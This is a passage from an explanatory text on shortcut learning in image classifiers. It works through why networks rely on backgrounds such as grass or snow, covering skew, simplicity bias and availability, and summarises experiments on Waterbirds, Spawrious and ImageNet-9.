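The list is an extreme case of overfitting. The trained neuron uses a shortcut, and its accuracy doesn't drop until grass stops predicting dogs. The snout rule stands in for the intended solution, which would need many more cues. Judged only by accuracy on the training photos, the snout rule would rank below both the list and the neuron.

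### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting can happen in a single neuron too. If a red cushion appears in three of the dog photos and none of the cat photos, the cushion perfectly predicts "dog" in the collection, and training drives its weight up without limit. Jurafsky and Martin define overfitting as fitting details that correlate with the label by accident. In new photos from the same source, the cushion is as likely to appear with a cat as with a dog, so a large enough held-out test reveals the mistake.

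Grass is different because its link with dogs is real in this collection. People photograph dogs on lawns and cats indoors, so new photos from the same source show the same link.

For this reason, two common remedies for overfitting don't work on grass. One is to collect more photos. This removes the cushion's advantage once enough cats lie on red cushions, but in a collection a hundred times larger, grass would still appear with 95% of the dogs and 5% of the cats, so its weight would still be 2.94. Geirhos and colleagues likewise report that enlarging a dataset rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts.

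The other remedy is to add to the loss a penalty for large weights, usually the sum of their squares multiplied by a constant. This keeps the cushion's weight from growing without limit. In the 200-photo example, it pulls the weights of grass and snout towards zero, but grass keeps the larger weight however strong the penalty is. The probabilities become less extreme, but the classifier still gives the same answers.

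### Stars and moons

The star and moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues are a purer case than the 200 photos, because position matched shape in all 4,000 training pictures. The three-layer network had 1,024 neurons in each layer, and each neuron received input from every neuron in the layer before. It classified all the training pictures correctly, but only 51.0% of 2,000 test pictures in which the shapes were in random positions, so it had learned position instead of shape.

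*Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient that three of the researchers wrote for general readers, argues that there is no reason to expect the network to use shape rather than location, since both rules work on the training images. But location may be easier to learn, because it needs only one neuron. If white pixels count as 1 and black pixels as 0, the neuron can have a weight of +1 for every pixel in the two quarters where stars appear and −1 for every pixel in the other two. A positive total then means "star". Shape is much harder to capture with a fixed weight for each pixel, because the same outline can fall on different pixels in each picture.

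A second network in the experiment fits this explanation. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the picture. It then averaged the results over the whole picture, which removed most information about position. Its final layer used these averages to compute a score for each label, and the network classified all of the training and test pictures correctly.

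The convolutional network may have scored 100% without recognising shapes. The test changed only the positions, so a network that counted white pixels would have got the same score. Geirhos and colleagues note that counting pixels would fail on a test with random sizes, but they don't describe giving this network such a test.

### When the examples do not settle the weights

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of failure, which the photos and the star pictures illustrate. The most accurate rule for the 200 photos has to rely on grass, so a rule based on the snout can't be as accurate. The paper calls this a structural failure. With the stars and moons, several rules fit equally well and the training data give no basis for choosing between them, which the paper calls underspecification.

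A single neuron can be underspecified too. Suppose the designer adds daylight as a third cue, and all the photos with grass, but no others, were taken in daylight. Daylight and grass then have the same value in every photo, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount. The sum of the two weights approaches 2.94, but the difference between them never changes.

If both weights start at 0, each ends up at 1.47. If the daylight weight starts at +1.5 and the grass weight at −1.5, they end up at 2.97 and −0.03. The two resulting neurons give identical scores to every photo in the collection, and no held-out test from the same source can distinguish them. But if a photo shows a dog with a visible snout on a lawn at night, the neuron with equal weights scores it at 2.20 and classifies it as "dog", while the other scores it at −0.80 and classifies it as "cat".

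D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example from epidemiology. Early in a simulated epidemic, the case numbers depend only on how fast infections grow, and many combinations of transmission rate and length of illness produce the same growth. Models that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, depending on where the fitting procedure started.

Neural networks normally start from small random weights, so chance could influence which rule they learn. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, changing only the random numbers. On ordinary test photos, the 50 networks were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation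 was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photos also poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

This result shows only that networks with the same test score can work differently, because pixelation isn't an incidental cue. Another of their tests, on ObjectNet, is closer to the case of the dog on the sofa. ObjectNet is a set of photos that show familiar kinds of objects in deliberately varied settings and positions. The 50 networks averaged 25.9% accuracy on it, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Nearly all of the networks shared this low accuracy, so their random starting weights explain little of it.

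## Why does training keep an incidental cue when a better one is available?

In the collection of 200 photos, grass matched the label more often than the snout did, so it makes sense that training favoured grass. The use of grass is harder to explain when the snout always matches the label. Suppose that 50 dogs all show a snout and 50 cats show none, and that 45 of the dogs are on grass and 45 of the cats are not. Grass then matches the label in 90 of the 100 photos. A neuron could classify every photo correctly from the snout alone, but logistic regression still gives grass a weight.

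### The first two steps

As with the 200 photos, both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 1 and each cue is +1 or −1. The error on every photo is therefore 0.5 at first, and the first step produces these weights:

snout: (100 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.50

grass: (90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.40

The neuron now classifies all 100 photos correctly. The 90 photos in which the cues agree score 0.9 in favour of the right label, and the 10 exceptions score 0.1. But the probabilities are still far from 100%, so training continues. The remaining error is 0.289 on each of the 90 photos and 0.475 on each of the 10:

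snout: 0.50 + (90 × 0.289 + 10 × 0.475) / 100 = 0.81

grass: 0.40 + (90 × 0.289 − 10 × 0.475) / 100 = 0.61

Each exception pulls the grass weight down harder than an ordinary photo pushes it up, but there are nine times as many ordinary photos.

Suppose training stops here and we test the neuron on a dog on a sofa with half its snout behind a cushion. If the snout's input is 0.5 instead of 1, the score is 0.40 − 0.61 = −0.21, so the neuron classifies the dog as a cat, even though the snout alone would have given the right answer.

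Longer training reduces the classifier's reliance on grass, but slowly. The last column of the table gives the grass weight divided by the snout weight, which is how visible a dog's snout must be to outweigh the absence of grass.

| Training steps | Snout weight | Grass weight | Snout input needed without grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
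| 100 | 4.05 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 6.39 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |

The neuron classifies the dog behind the cushion correctly from step 16 onwards. If the snout's input is only 0.1, it still classifies the dog as a cat after 10,000 steps.

The grass weight levels off because the two groups of photos end up pulling equally hard. Once the scores are large, the error on a photo is close to e^(−score). With s for the snout weight and g for the grass weight, the pulls balance when

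90 × e^(−(s + g)) = 10 × e^(−(s − g))

The snout weight cancels out, leaving e^(2g) = 9, so g = (ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.10. The snout weight itself never reaches such a balance, because every photo increases it. But the increases shrink as the errors do, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to it.

### Statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call this effect statistical skew. They wanted to know why classifiers rely on backgrounds even when the shape of the object settles the label. To rule out simpler explanations, they considered only tasks that meet five conditions:

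- The intended cue alone always gives the right label.
- The intended cue has the same distribution in training and in testing.
- Among examples with the same label, the intended and incidental cues are independent.
- The incidental cue has only two values in training.
- The classifier receives the two cues as separate inputs.

The first condition excludes the 200 photos, where the snout sometimes indicated the wrong label. The fifth excludes cases where the classifier has trouble telling the cues apart.

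The theorem concerns linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum as the dog neuron does. It assumes that the intended cue looks the same in the ordinary examples and the exceptions, as it does in the 100 photos. It also assumes that the weights start at zero and that training takes infinitely small steps, using a loss that behaves much like that of logistic regression.

Under these assumptions, the incidental cue's share of the score, relative to the intended cue's, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. It shrinks more slowly when the incidental cue matches the label more often. If the cue matches the label in a fraction p of the examples, the upper bound on its share is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, 2.2 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.99. Real training always stops before the share reaches zero.

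Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. To make a control set, they copied each image several times and added an incidental cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the rest. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplication changes how often the cue matches the label without adding harder or easier images.

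One task was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an extra colour channel that was entirely on or off. The other used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, with coloured lines drawn across them. When the incidental cue changed, networks trained on the uneven set were less accurate in both tasks than those trained on the control set. The images were the same in both sets, so the difference must come from the counts.

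### Geometric skew

Unlimited training would not always remove the incidental cue. If a weighted sum can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on this kind of loss gradually approaches the separator with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Finding this separator is equivalent to finding the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label.

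With the 100 photos, the answer is a snout weight of 1 and a grass weight of 0. All the snout inputs are equally strong, so grass cannot widen the margin. But suppose that some of the 90 ordinary photos are unclear, with a snout input only half as strong as usual, while the 10 exceptions are all clear. Using the snout alone now takes a weight of 2, because the unclear photos would otherwise score less than 1. A snout weight of 4/3 and a grass weight of 1/3 also work:

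unclear photo, grass matches: 0.5 × 4/3 + 1/3 = 1

clear photo, grass contradicts: 4/3 − 1/3 = 1

These weights have size 1.37 instead of 2, which widens the margin from 0.50 to 0.73. Grass helps the separator with the difficult photos in the large group, and in the few exceptions the snout is clear enough to outweigh it. But a new photo of a dog on a sofa, with a snout input of 0.2, scores 0.27 − 0.33 = −0.07, so the neuron classifies it as a cat.

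Even if the exceptions are ordinary photos, they may be easier to fit because there are few of them, and a small sample is less likely to include a very difficult case. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting digits and CIFAR-10 photos required larger weights as they added training images. They suspect that rare, difficult examples are the reason, but they report the growth only as an observation.

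They call the resulting imbalance geometric skew. Let R be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by the intended cue, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples that way. If the incidental cue is coded as +1 or −1, its weight in the widest-margin separator is roughly between

1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1

When the exceptions are so easy that R is 0.01, the incidental weight is at least 0.8. An example that scored 1 would then drop to −0.6 or lower if its background changed, because the cue would count against the label instead of for it. When the exceptions are as hard as the whole collection, R is 1 and the upper limit on the incidental weight is 0. In the example above, R is 0.5, and the bounds are too loose to narrow down the weight much.

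Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on a real dataset about obesity. A widest-margin classifier trained on the original data classified everyone in the test set correctly and made almost no use of whether a person took public transport. They then selected a training sample in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A classifier trained on this sample correctly classified 99.5% of the test cases where public transport matched the label, but only 57.2% where it didn't.

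Their tests on neural networks give less direct support, because the margin of a network has no agreed definition. In one test, each CIFAR-10 photo had a line drawn across it, and half of the time the line had the colour assigned to the photo's class. A ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the link between colour and class changed.

In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted nearly all the training photos in the Asirra cat and dog dataset blue and about 20 of them green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photos were green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points, even though colour had never predicted the label. They think the network relied partly on the difference between the blue and green channels. In a blue photo, this difference is a copy of the picture at nearly full strength, and in a green photo it is the negative of that copy. Their argument is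 informal, but it shows that an incidental cue can be something nobody would notice in the photos.

Nagarajan and colleagues also show that, in tasks that meet their five conditions, a linear classifier does not rely on the incidental cue if neither skew is present.

### When every cue is equally reliable

The two skews explain why an imperfect cue keeps some weight next to a perfect one, but not why a network prefers one of several perfect cues. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues studied this preference by building training sets in which several cues always changed together. For example, every picture of the first class might show a small white square, and every picture of the second a large red ellipse. A network could then classify every training picture correctly by colour, size or shape alone.

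The test pictures covered all combinations of these properties. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network's answers once for each property, such as colour or shape, treating that property as the correct cue. With three classes, a network that relies only on colour gets 100% when scored on colour and 33.3% when scored on any other property.

The researchers trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different starting weights: a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. All three relied mainly on colour and scored nearly 100% on the colour test. The feedforward network and the transformer ignored the other cues almost completely. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mainly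 on size.

With photos of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so they probably also used at least one cue that nobody had labelled.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn to classify the training pictures by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour required about 1,200 adjustable numbers, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 could not fully learn orientation. The ranking from simplest to most complex matches the ResNet's order of preference.

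Their explanation is that more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. For example, far more settings implement a rule about colour than one about orientation. In support, they found that the further training started from a solution based on shape, size or orientation, the more the networks ended up using colour. When they instead moved the starting point away from a colour solution, the networks kept using colour even from far away.

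The evidence that complexity causes the preference is weaker than the evidence that the preference exists. It consists of a ranking of four cues, with complexity measured by how large a ResNet must be to learn each cue. This nearly measures how hard the cue is for a ResNet, so it is not surprising that ResNets avoid the cues that score high.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by defining simplicity without reference to any network. By their definition, a cue is simpler if its best decision boundary has fewer straight pieces. One piece is enough if the cue is high in one class and low in the other, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands as the cue increases.

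Researchers trained networks on data with 50 cues, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly. One cue separated the classes with a single threshold, and each of the others needed four. To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which removed its relation to the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the others at once made essentially no difference.

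Networks behaved in the same way with pictures that each had a handwritten digit above a photo. The digit was always a zero when the photo showed a car and a one when it showed a truck, and the networks used only the digit.

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits. Many researchers had considered it a strength, because simple rules often work well on new examples. Shah and colleagues found that it can reduce accuracy even on an in-distribution test. In one dataset, they made the simple cue uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited it to at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues still allowed 100%. The networks kept using the simple cue. They compare this to telling swans from bears by colour, which fails for polar bears.

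This result conflicts with an explanation based only on the maximum margin. In these datasets, the separator with the widest margin would combine many cues, but the networks learned a small-margin boundary that used only one. Nagarajan and colleagues, in turn, argue that simplicity bias can't explain their cases, where the intended cue already needs only a single cut and the incidental cue is less reliable. The two accounts seem to cover different situations, and a real photo collection may well involve both.

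The experiments also rely on artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers have used datasets whose features are obvious. Morwani and colleagues provide a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one layer between the inputs and the final layer.

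Simplicity bias can also do harm without any incidental cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network may perform worse on one group of examples than on another only because the first is harder to learn, even if the training set contains equal numbers of both.

### Availability

A cue can be easy to use for reasons other than a simple decision boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). A lawn that fills most of a photo is probably more available than a snout that fills a small part of it.

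Hermann and colleagues generated data from two cues and varied their relative reliability and strength. The intended cue was always 90% reliable. The other was never more reliable than that, but it could be many times stronger in the input. Since neither cue was perfect, even the best possible classifier could make some use of both, so they measured how much more a network relied on the stronger cue than that classifier would.

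When two cues were equally reliable, networks preferred the stronger one. If it was strong enough, they preferred it even when it was less reliable. When the stronger cue was 64 times as strong as the other and 85% reliable, networks with more layers were more biased toward it. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear neurons was enough to produce it.

The neuron from the 200-photo example helps explain why linear models differ from nonlinear ones. If the designer makes grass a stronger input by coding it as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the grass weight grows faster at first. But training ends with half the weight, so every score is the same as before. Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues prove for two-layer networks that availability affects which cue a nonlinear network relies on, but has no such effect in a linear one.

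In their test with images, Hermann and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label with a set reliability. The larger the circle was, the more the network relied on its colour. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even though it was less reliable than the square's. The researchers suggest that this may be why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photo than the object does.

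A cue's availability, unlike its reliability, is hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing ideas of what makes a feature simple: it varies slowly across the input, it can be recovered with a weighted sum from an untrained network's representation, it depends on only a few input dimensions, or it has a short description.

Availability is also hard to measure separately from reliability. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of an incidental cue increased when the researchers made the cue match the label more often. The measure also missed an incidental cue in a set of bird photos when the network learned another one first. Saying that a network relied on grass because grass was more available therefore explains little unless someone can measure availability before training.

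### How reliable a cue is early in training

The dog neuron's weights grow fastest in the first few steps, so a cue's reliability at that stage plausibly matters most. Park, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They assigned a texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, blended one into each photo, and varied how often it matched the object. In the test photos, the texture never matched the object, so a network could follow one or the other.

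Two convolutional networks were first trained with textures of different reliability, then trained further on photos in which the texture always matched. The table shows the averages for both networks. An epoch is one pass through the training photos.

| Texture matched early in training | Further epochs with matching textures | Followed the object | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | 30.5% | 6.8% |
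| 75% | 0 | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 10% (chance) | 1 | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1 | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 10% (chance) | 48 | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 48 | 0% | 100% |

Unreliable textures early in training made the networks rely more on the object. But one epoch with matching textures removed most of this benefit, and 48 epochs removed all of it. Park and colleagues conclude that good early training can reduce or delay the use of an incidental cue but does not prevent it if later training makes the cue reliable again.

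An early advantage lasted longer with handwritten digits. A small convolutional network was first trained on pictures whose texture matched the digit either 25% or 75% of the time, then for one epoch with textures chosen to favour the shortcut. After that epoch, it still classified 63.3% of the test pictures by the digit if the texture had matched 25% of the time, and 12.5% if it had matched 75% of the time.

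Park and colleagues also took networks that others had trained, kept their internal features fixed, and trained only a new final layer on the CIFAR-10 photos with textures. Averaged over seven sets of features, one of which was the raw pixels, the classifiers followed the object in 56.9% of the test photos if the texture had matched at chance level during training, but only 11.4% if it had always matched. The texture's reliability stayed the same throughout this training, so the result shows that reliability matters but not whether timing does.

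Degrading the training photos did not help. When Park and colleagues did this but let the texture match every time, the classifiers followed the object in just 5.6% of the test photos. All these textures were artificial, so the percentages don't show how strongly networks rely on the textures in ordinary photos.

### Networks that learn their own cues

The theorems about the two skews assume that the classifier receives the snout and the grass as ready-made inputs. A real network has to learn to detect snouts from pixels during training. Green areas are much easier to detect, so the network might give grass a large weight before it has a usable snout cue, even though a person can see in the photos that a better cue is available.

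The theory of availability only partly fills this gap. Hermann and colleagues' proof treats a very wide network as a method that compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out how a network's internal features change as it learns. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof comes closer to filling the gap, because its intended cue is an XOR, which a single neuron cannot compute, but it covers only a small network.

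A simpler explanation is that the network may not detect the intended cue reliably. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that shape always determines the label, and a person can recognise nearly every dog by its shape, but the snout detector that a network learns may still be wrong fairly often. Grass would then add useful information, as it did in the 200 photos, so the network would have a good statistical reason to use it.

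Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim that the two skews are the only causes in deep networks. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained on the control set, which had neither skew, still lost some accuracy when the coloured lines changed. They suspect this loss comes from how neural networks learn their internal features.

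## How much do trained image classifiers depend on the background?

Skews and availability explain why a classifier might use the background, but not how much real classifiers use it. To measure this, researchers need photos of objects without their usual backgrounds. Some have looked for photos of animals in unusual places, and others have cut objects out of photos and pasted them onto different backgrounds.

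### Animals in unfamiliar places

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial labelling service on three photos of cows. For cows on a pasture, the service gave "cow" a confidence of 99%. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photo, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three chosen photos illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

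The main experiment in the same paper used camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild that take a photo when they detect heat or movement. All photos from one camera have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photos from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1, on photos from ten locations, then tested it on photos taken at those locations on other days and on photos from nine new locations.

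| What the classifier received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Each location has its own mix of species, so a particular bush or rock can predict the animal, just as grass predicted dogs. But new locations also differ in lighting and camera angle. The second row helps to separate these causes, because cropping to the box removes most of the background. Cropping halves the difference in percentage points, although the error still more than doubles at new locations. Part of that reduction comes from the animal being larger in the cropped input, which makes it easier to recognise at any location.

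These photos are still in use. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photos from the Serengeti to test how well classifiers transfer between regions.

### A classifier built to use snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately built a classifier that relied on the background, to find out whether people would notice. They selected 20 training photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an existing Inception network. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

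The researchers showed ten test photos and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had labeled eight photos correctly and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photos with explanations, which displayed only the parts of each photo that had contributed most to the answer.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
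|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers deliberately made this classifier confuse huskies with wolves because of snow, so the experiment can't show that image classifiers do this on their own, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. More than half of a trained audience missed the fault when they saw only the classifier's answers, even though both of its errors pointed to it. The explanations probably account for most of the improvement, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations.

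### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained in the usual way. They grouped ImageNet photos into nine broad categories, such as dogs and musical instruments, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them to create a test called ImageNet-9.

"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" reports that classifiers could name the category from the background alone far more often than chance. When backgrounds were chosen to mislead the classifier, it mislabelled up to 87.5% of the objects it could otherwise recognise. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for a harmful background for each object. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on the background.

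Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, provide newer results for two ordinarily trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16.

| Background | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 76.2% | 79.4% |
| From another photo of the same category | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| From a randomly chosen category | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| No natural background | 60.1% | 64.0% |

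The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because the images in both contain pasted objects. Replacing a background from the right category with a random one lowers accuracy by 14.1 percentage points for the ResNet and 13.1 for the transformer.

The last row shows that the networks score 12.7 and 11.6 points lower with no background than with a suitable one, nearly as large a drop as with a random one. This suggests that, on average, the loss comes mainly from lacking a helpful background, and that a misleading one adds little. But part of the drop with no background may occur because ordinary training photos rarely show an object with nothing around it.

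### Birds on land and water

Many later studies use Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photos from one collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background:

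| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify about 95% of the training pictures and about half of the test pictures. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every land bird on water.

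Real networks do much better than that. In Wang and Lu's experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.0% of test pictures in which bird and background matched, and 74.6% of those in its worst group. ViT-B/16 scored 98.2% and 77.0%. Both networks therefore recognise most birds on the wrong background, but make many more mistakes there.

The background may not cause all of these mistakes. The training pictures contain more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, which may push a network towards "landbird" in uncertain cases. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work in which balancing the two classes alone removed most of the difficulty.

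### Four dog breeds in six settings

Lynch and colleagues wanted a harder test with equal numbers of each class, so they built Spawrious, a set of 152,064 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis. Each picture shows a dog on a beach, in a desert, on dirt, in a jungle, in the mountains or in snow. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into images, and varied the fur colour, pose and time of day in the descriptions. A second program captioned each picture, and they kept only pictures whose captions contained keywords such as "dog".

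The set comes in several versions. In one of them, the settings are arranged like this:

| Breed | Usual setting in training | Other setting in training | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Beach | Mountains |
| Dachshund | Mountains | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Beach | Jungle |

The training pictures come in two batches, called environments. In the first, 97% of the bulldogs are in the jungle and 3% are on the beach. In the second, the shares are 87% and 13%. The other breeds have the same shares in their own settings. Some training methods can use the difference between the batches as a sign that the link between breed and setting is unstable.

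If the two batches are equally large, 92% of the training pictures show a dog in its breed's usual setting. A classifier could label these correctly from the setting alone, guess the breed of the dogs on the beach, and be right on about 94% of the training pictures. It would then mislabel every test picture, because each breed's test setting is another breed's usual training setting.

Other versions link pairs of breeds to pairs of settings. In training, two breeds appear only in two of the settings, and the other two breeds appear only in two others. The test swaps the pairs of settings. The setting only narrows the choice to two breeds, so the network has to learn something about the dogs. But no training picture contradicts the link between the pairs.

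The table shows the test accuracy of two ordinarily trained networks. Both had already learned to classify ImageNet photos.

| Version | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One usual setting per breed, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One usual setting per breed, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One usual setting per breed, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Pairs of breeds and settings, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Pairs of breeds and settings, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
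| Pairs of breeds and settings, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Accuracy was 98 to 99% on new pictures with the same arrangement as in training, compared with 25% for guessing. As with Waterbirds, the networks use the animal in many of the pictures, but the wrong setting makes them much less reliable.

The mistakes also suggest that the networks rely on the setting. In the hard version with one usual setting per breed, the most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as Labradors. The test dachshunds were in snow, where most of the training Labradors had been. In one example from Lynch and colleagues, a network labels a bulldog in the mountains as a dachshund.

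These percentages may not be typical. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by testing an ordinary classifier on different arrangements, so the hard versions are hard partly because they were selected to be. Stable Diffusion also draws the dog and the setting together, so a dog in snow may differ from a dog in the jungle in its posture or in the light on its fur, and some of the lost accuracy may come from such differences.

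### Giving the same dog new surroundings

Wang and Lu avoid most of this problem by comparing two pictures of the same dog. They start with a Spawrious picture and replace everything around the dog in four steps:

1. One program finds the dog and a second one traces its outline. The researchers accept the outline only if the two programs largely agree: the area that both mark as dog has to exceed 80% of the area that at least one of them marks.
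2. They choose a second picture at random from one of the other five settings, regardless of breed. A third program erases the dog in it and fills the gap with scenery. It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the one with the fewest detectable traces of an animal.
3. They paste the first dog into the empty scene in the same position and at the same size, and blend a few pixels around the edge.
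4. They check that the dog still looks the same and discard failed pairs.

The dog's own pixels stay the same, but the researchers widen its outline by three pixels before blending, so a thin rim of the old background can remain. The fur also keeps the lighting of the old scene. For Waterbirds, Wang and Lu can use the original cut-out birds and swap the land background for water.

One test of whether a network relies on the background compares its scores for a picture before and after the background is swapped. A pair counts only if the swap lowers the score of the network's original answer by at least 0.5. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 0.5 would reduce a probability of 90% to about 85%, so the answer often doesn't change. Across Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds, 51.4% of the pairs passed this test. With a stricter limit of 1.0, 35.7%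 passed, so the effect of the background varies a lot from picture to picture.

### Following the background through the network

Wang and Lu then asked how deep into the network the effect of the surroundings can still be undone. They run the network on both pictures and record the activity in every layer. In one layer of the original run, they take the positions that correspond to the surroundings and overwrite their activity with the activity from the swapped picture. The rest of the network then continues from there. They repeat this separately for each layer and calculate how much of the effect disappears:

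share undone = (original score − score after overwriting) / (original score − score for the swapped picture)

Suppose the original picture scores 4 for "bulldog" and the swapped picture scores 2. If overwriting an early layer gives a score of 2.2 and overwriting a late layer gives 3.8, the first has undone 90% of the effect and the second only 10%. Wang and Lu use the term "lock-in" when the share undone stays at or below 20% for three layers in a row.

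The table shows how often lock-in occurred among the pairs that passed the first test, and the median depth at which it began. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Pictures | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious (pairs of breeds, hard) | ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 0.64 |
| Spawrious (pairs of breeds, hard) | ViT-B/16 | 88.9% | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-9 | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 0.67 |
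| ImageNet-9 | ViT-B/16 | 87.1% | 0.63 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |

Wang and Lu describe this as classifiers continuing to use a cue after its removal, which is easy to misunderstand because the picture that enters the network still shows the jungle. The researchers remove the jungle only from its original place in one layer, after earlier layers have passed information about it to other positions, including those that cover the dog. If the network receives the swapped picture from the start, the jungle has no such effect.

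The vision transformer's design accounts for some of the lock-in. Besides the image patches, the network has one extra position that collects information from all of them, and Wang and Lu never overwrite it. In the standard design, the final layer uses only this position, so overwriting the patches at the end can't change the answer. The interesting result is that overwriting the patches stops controlling the answer as early as about 60% of the way through the network.

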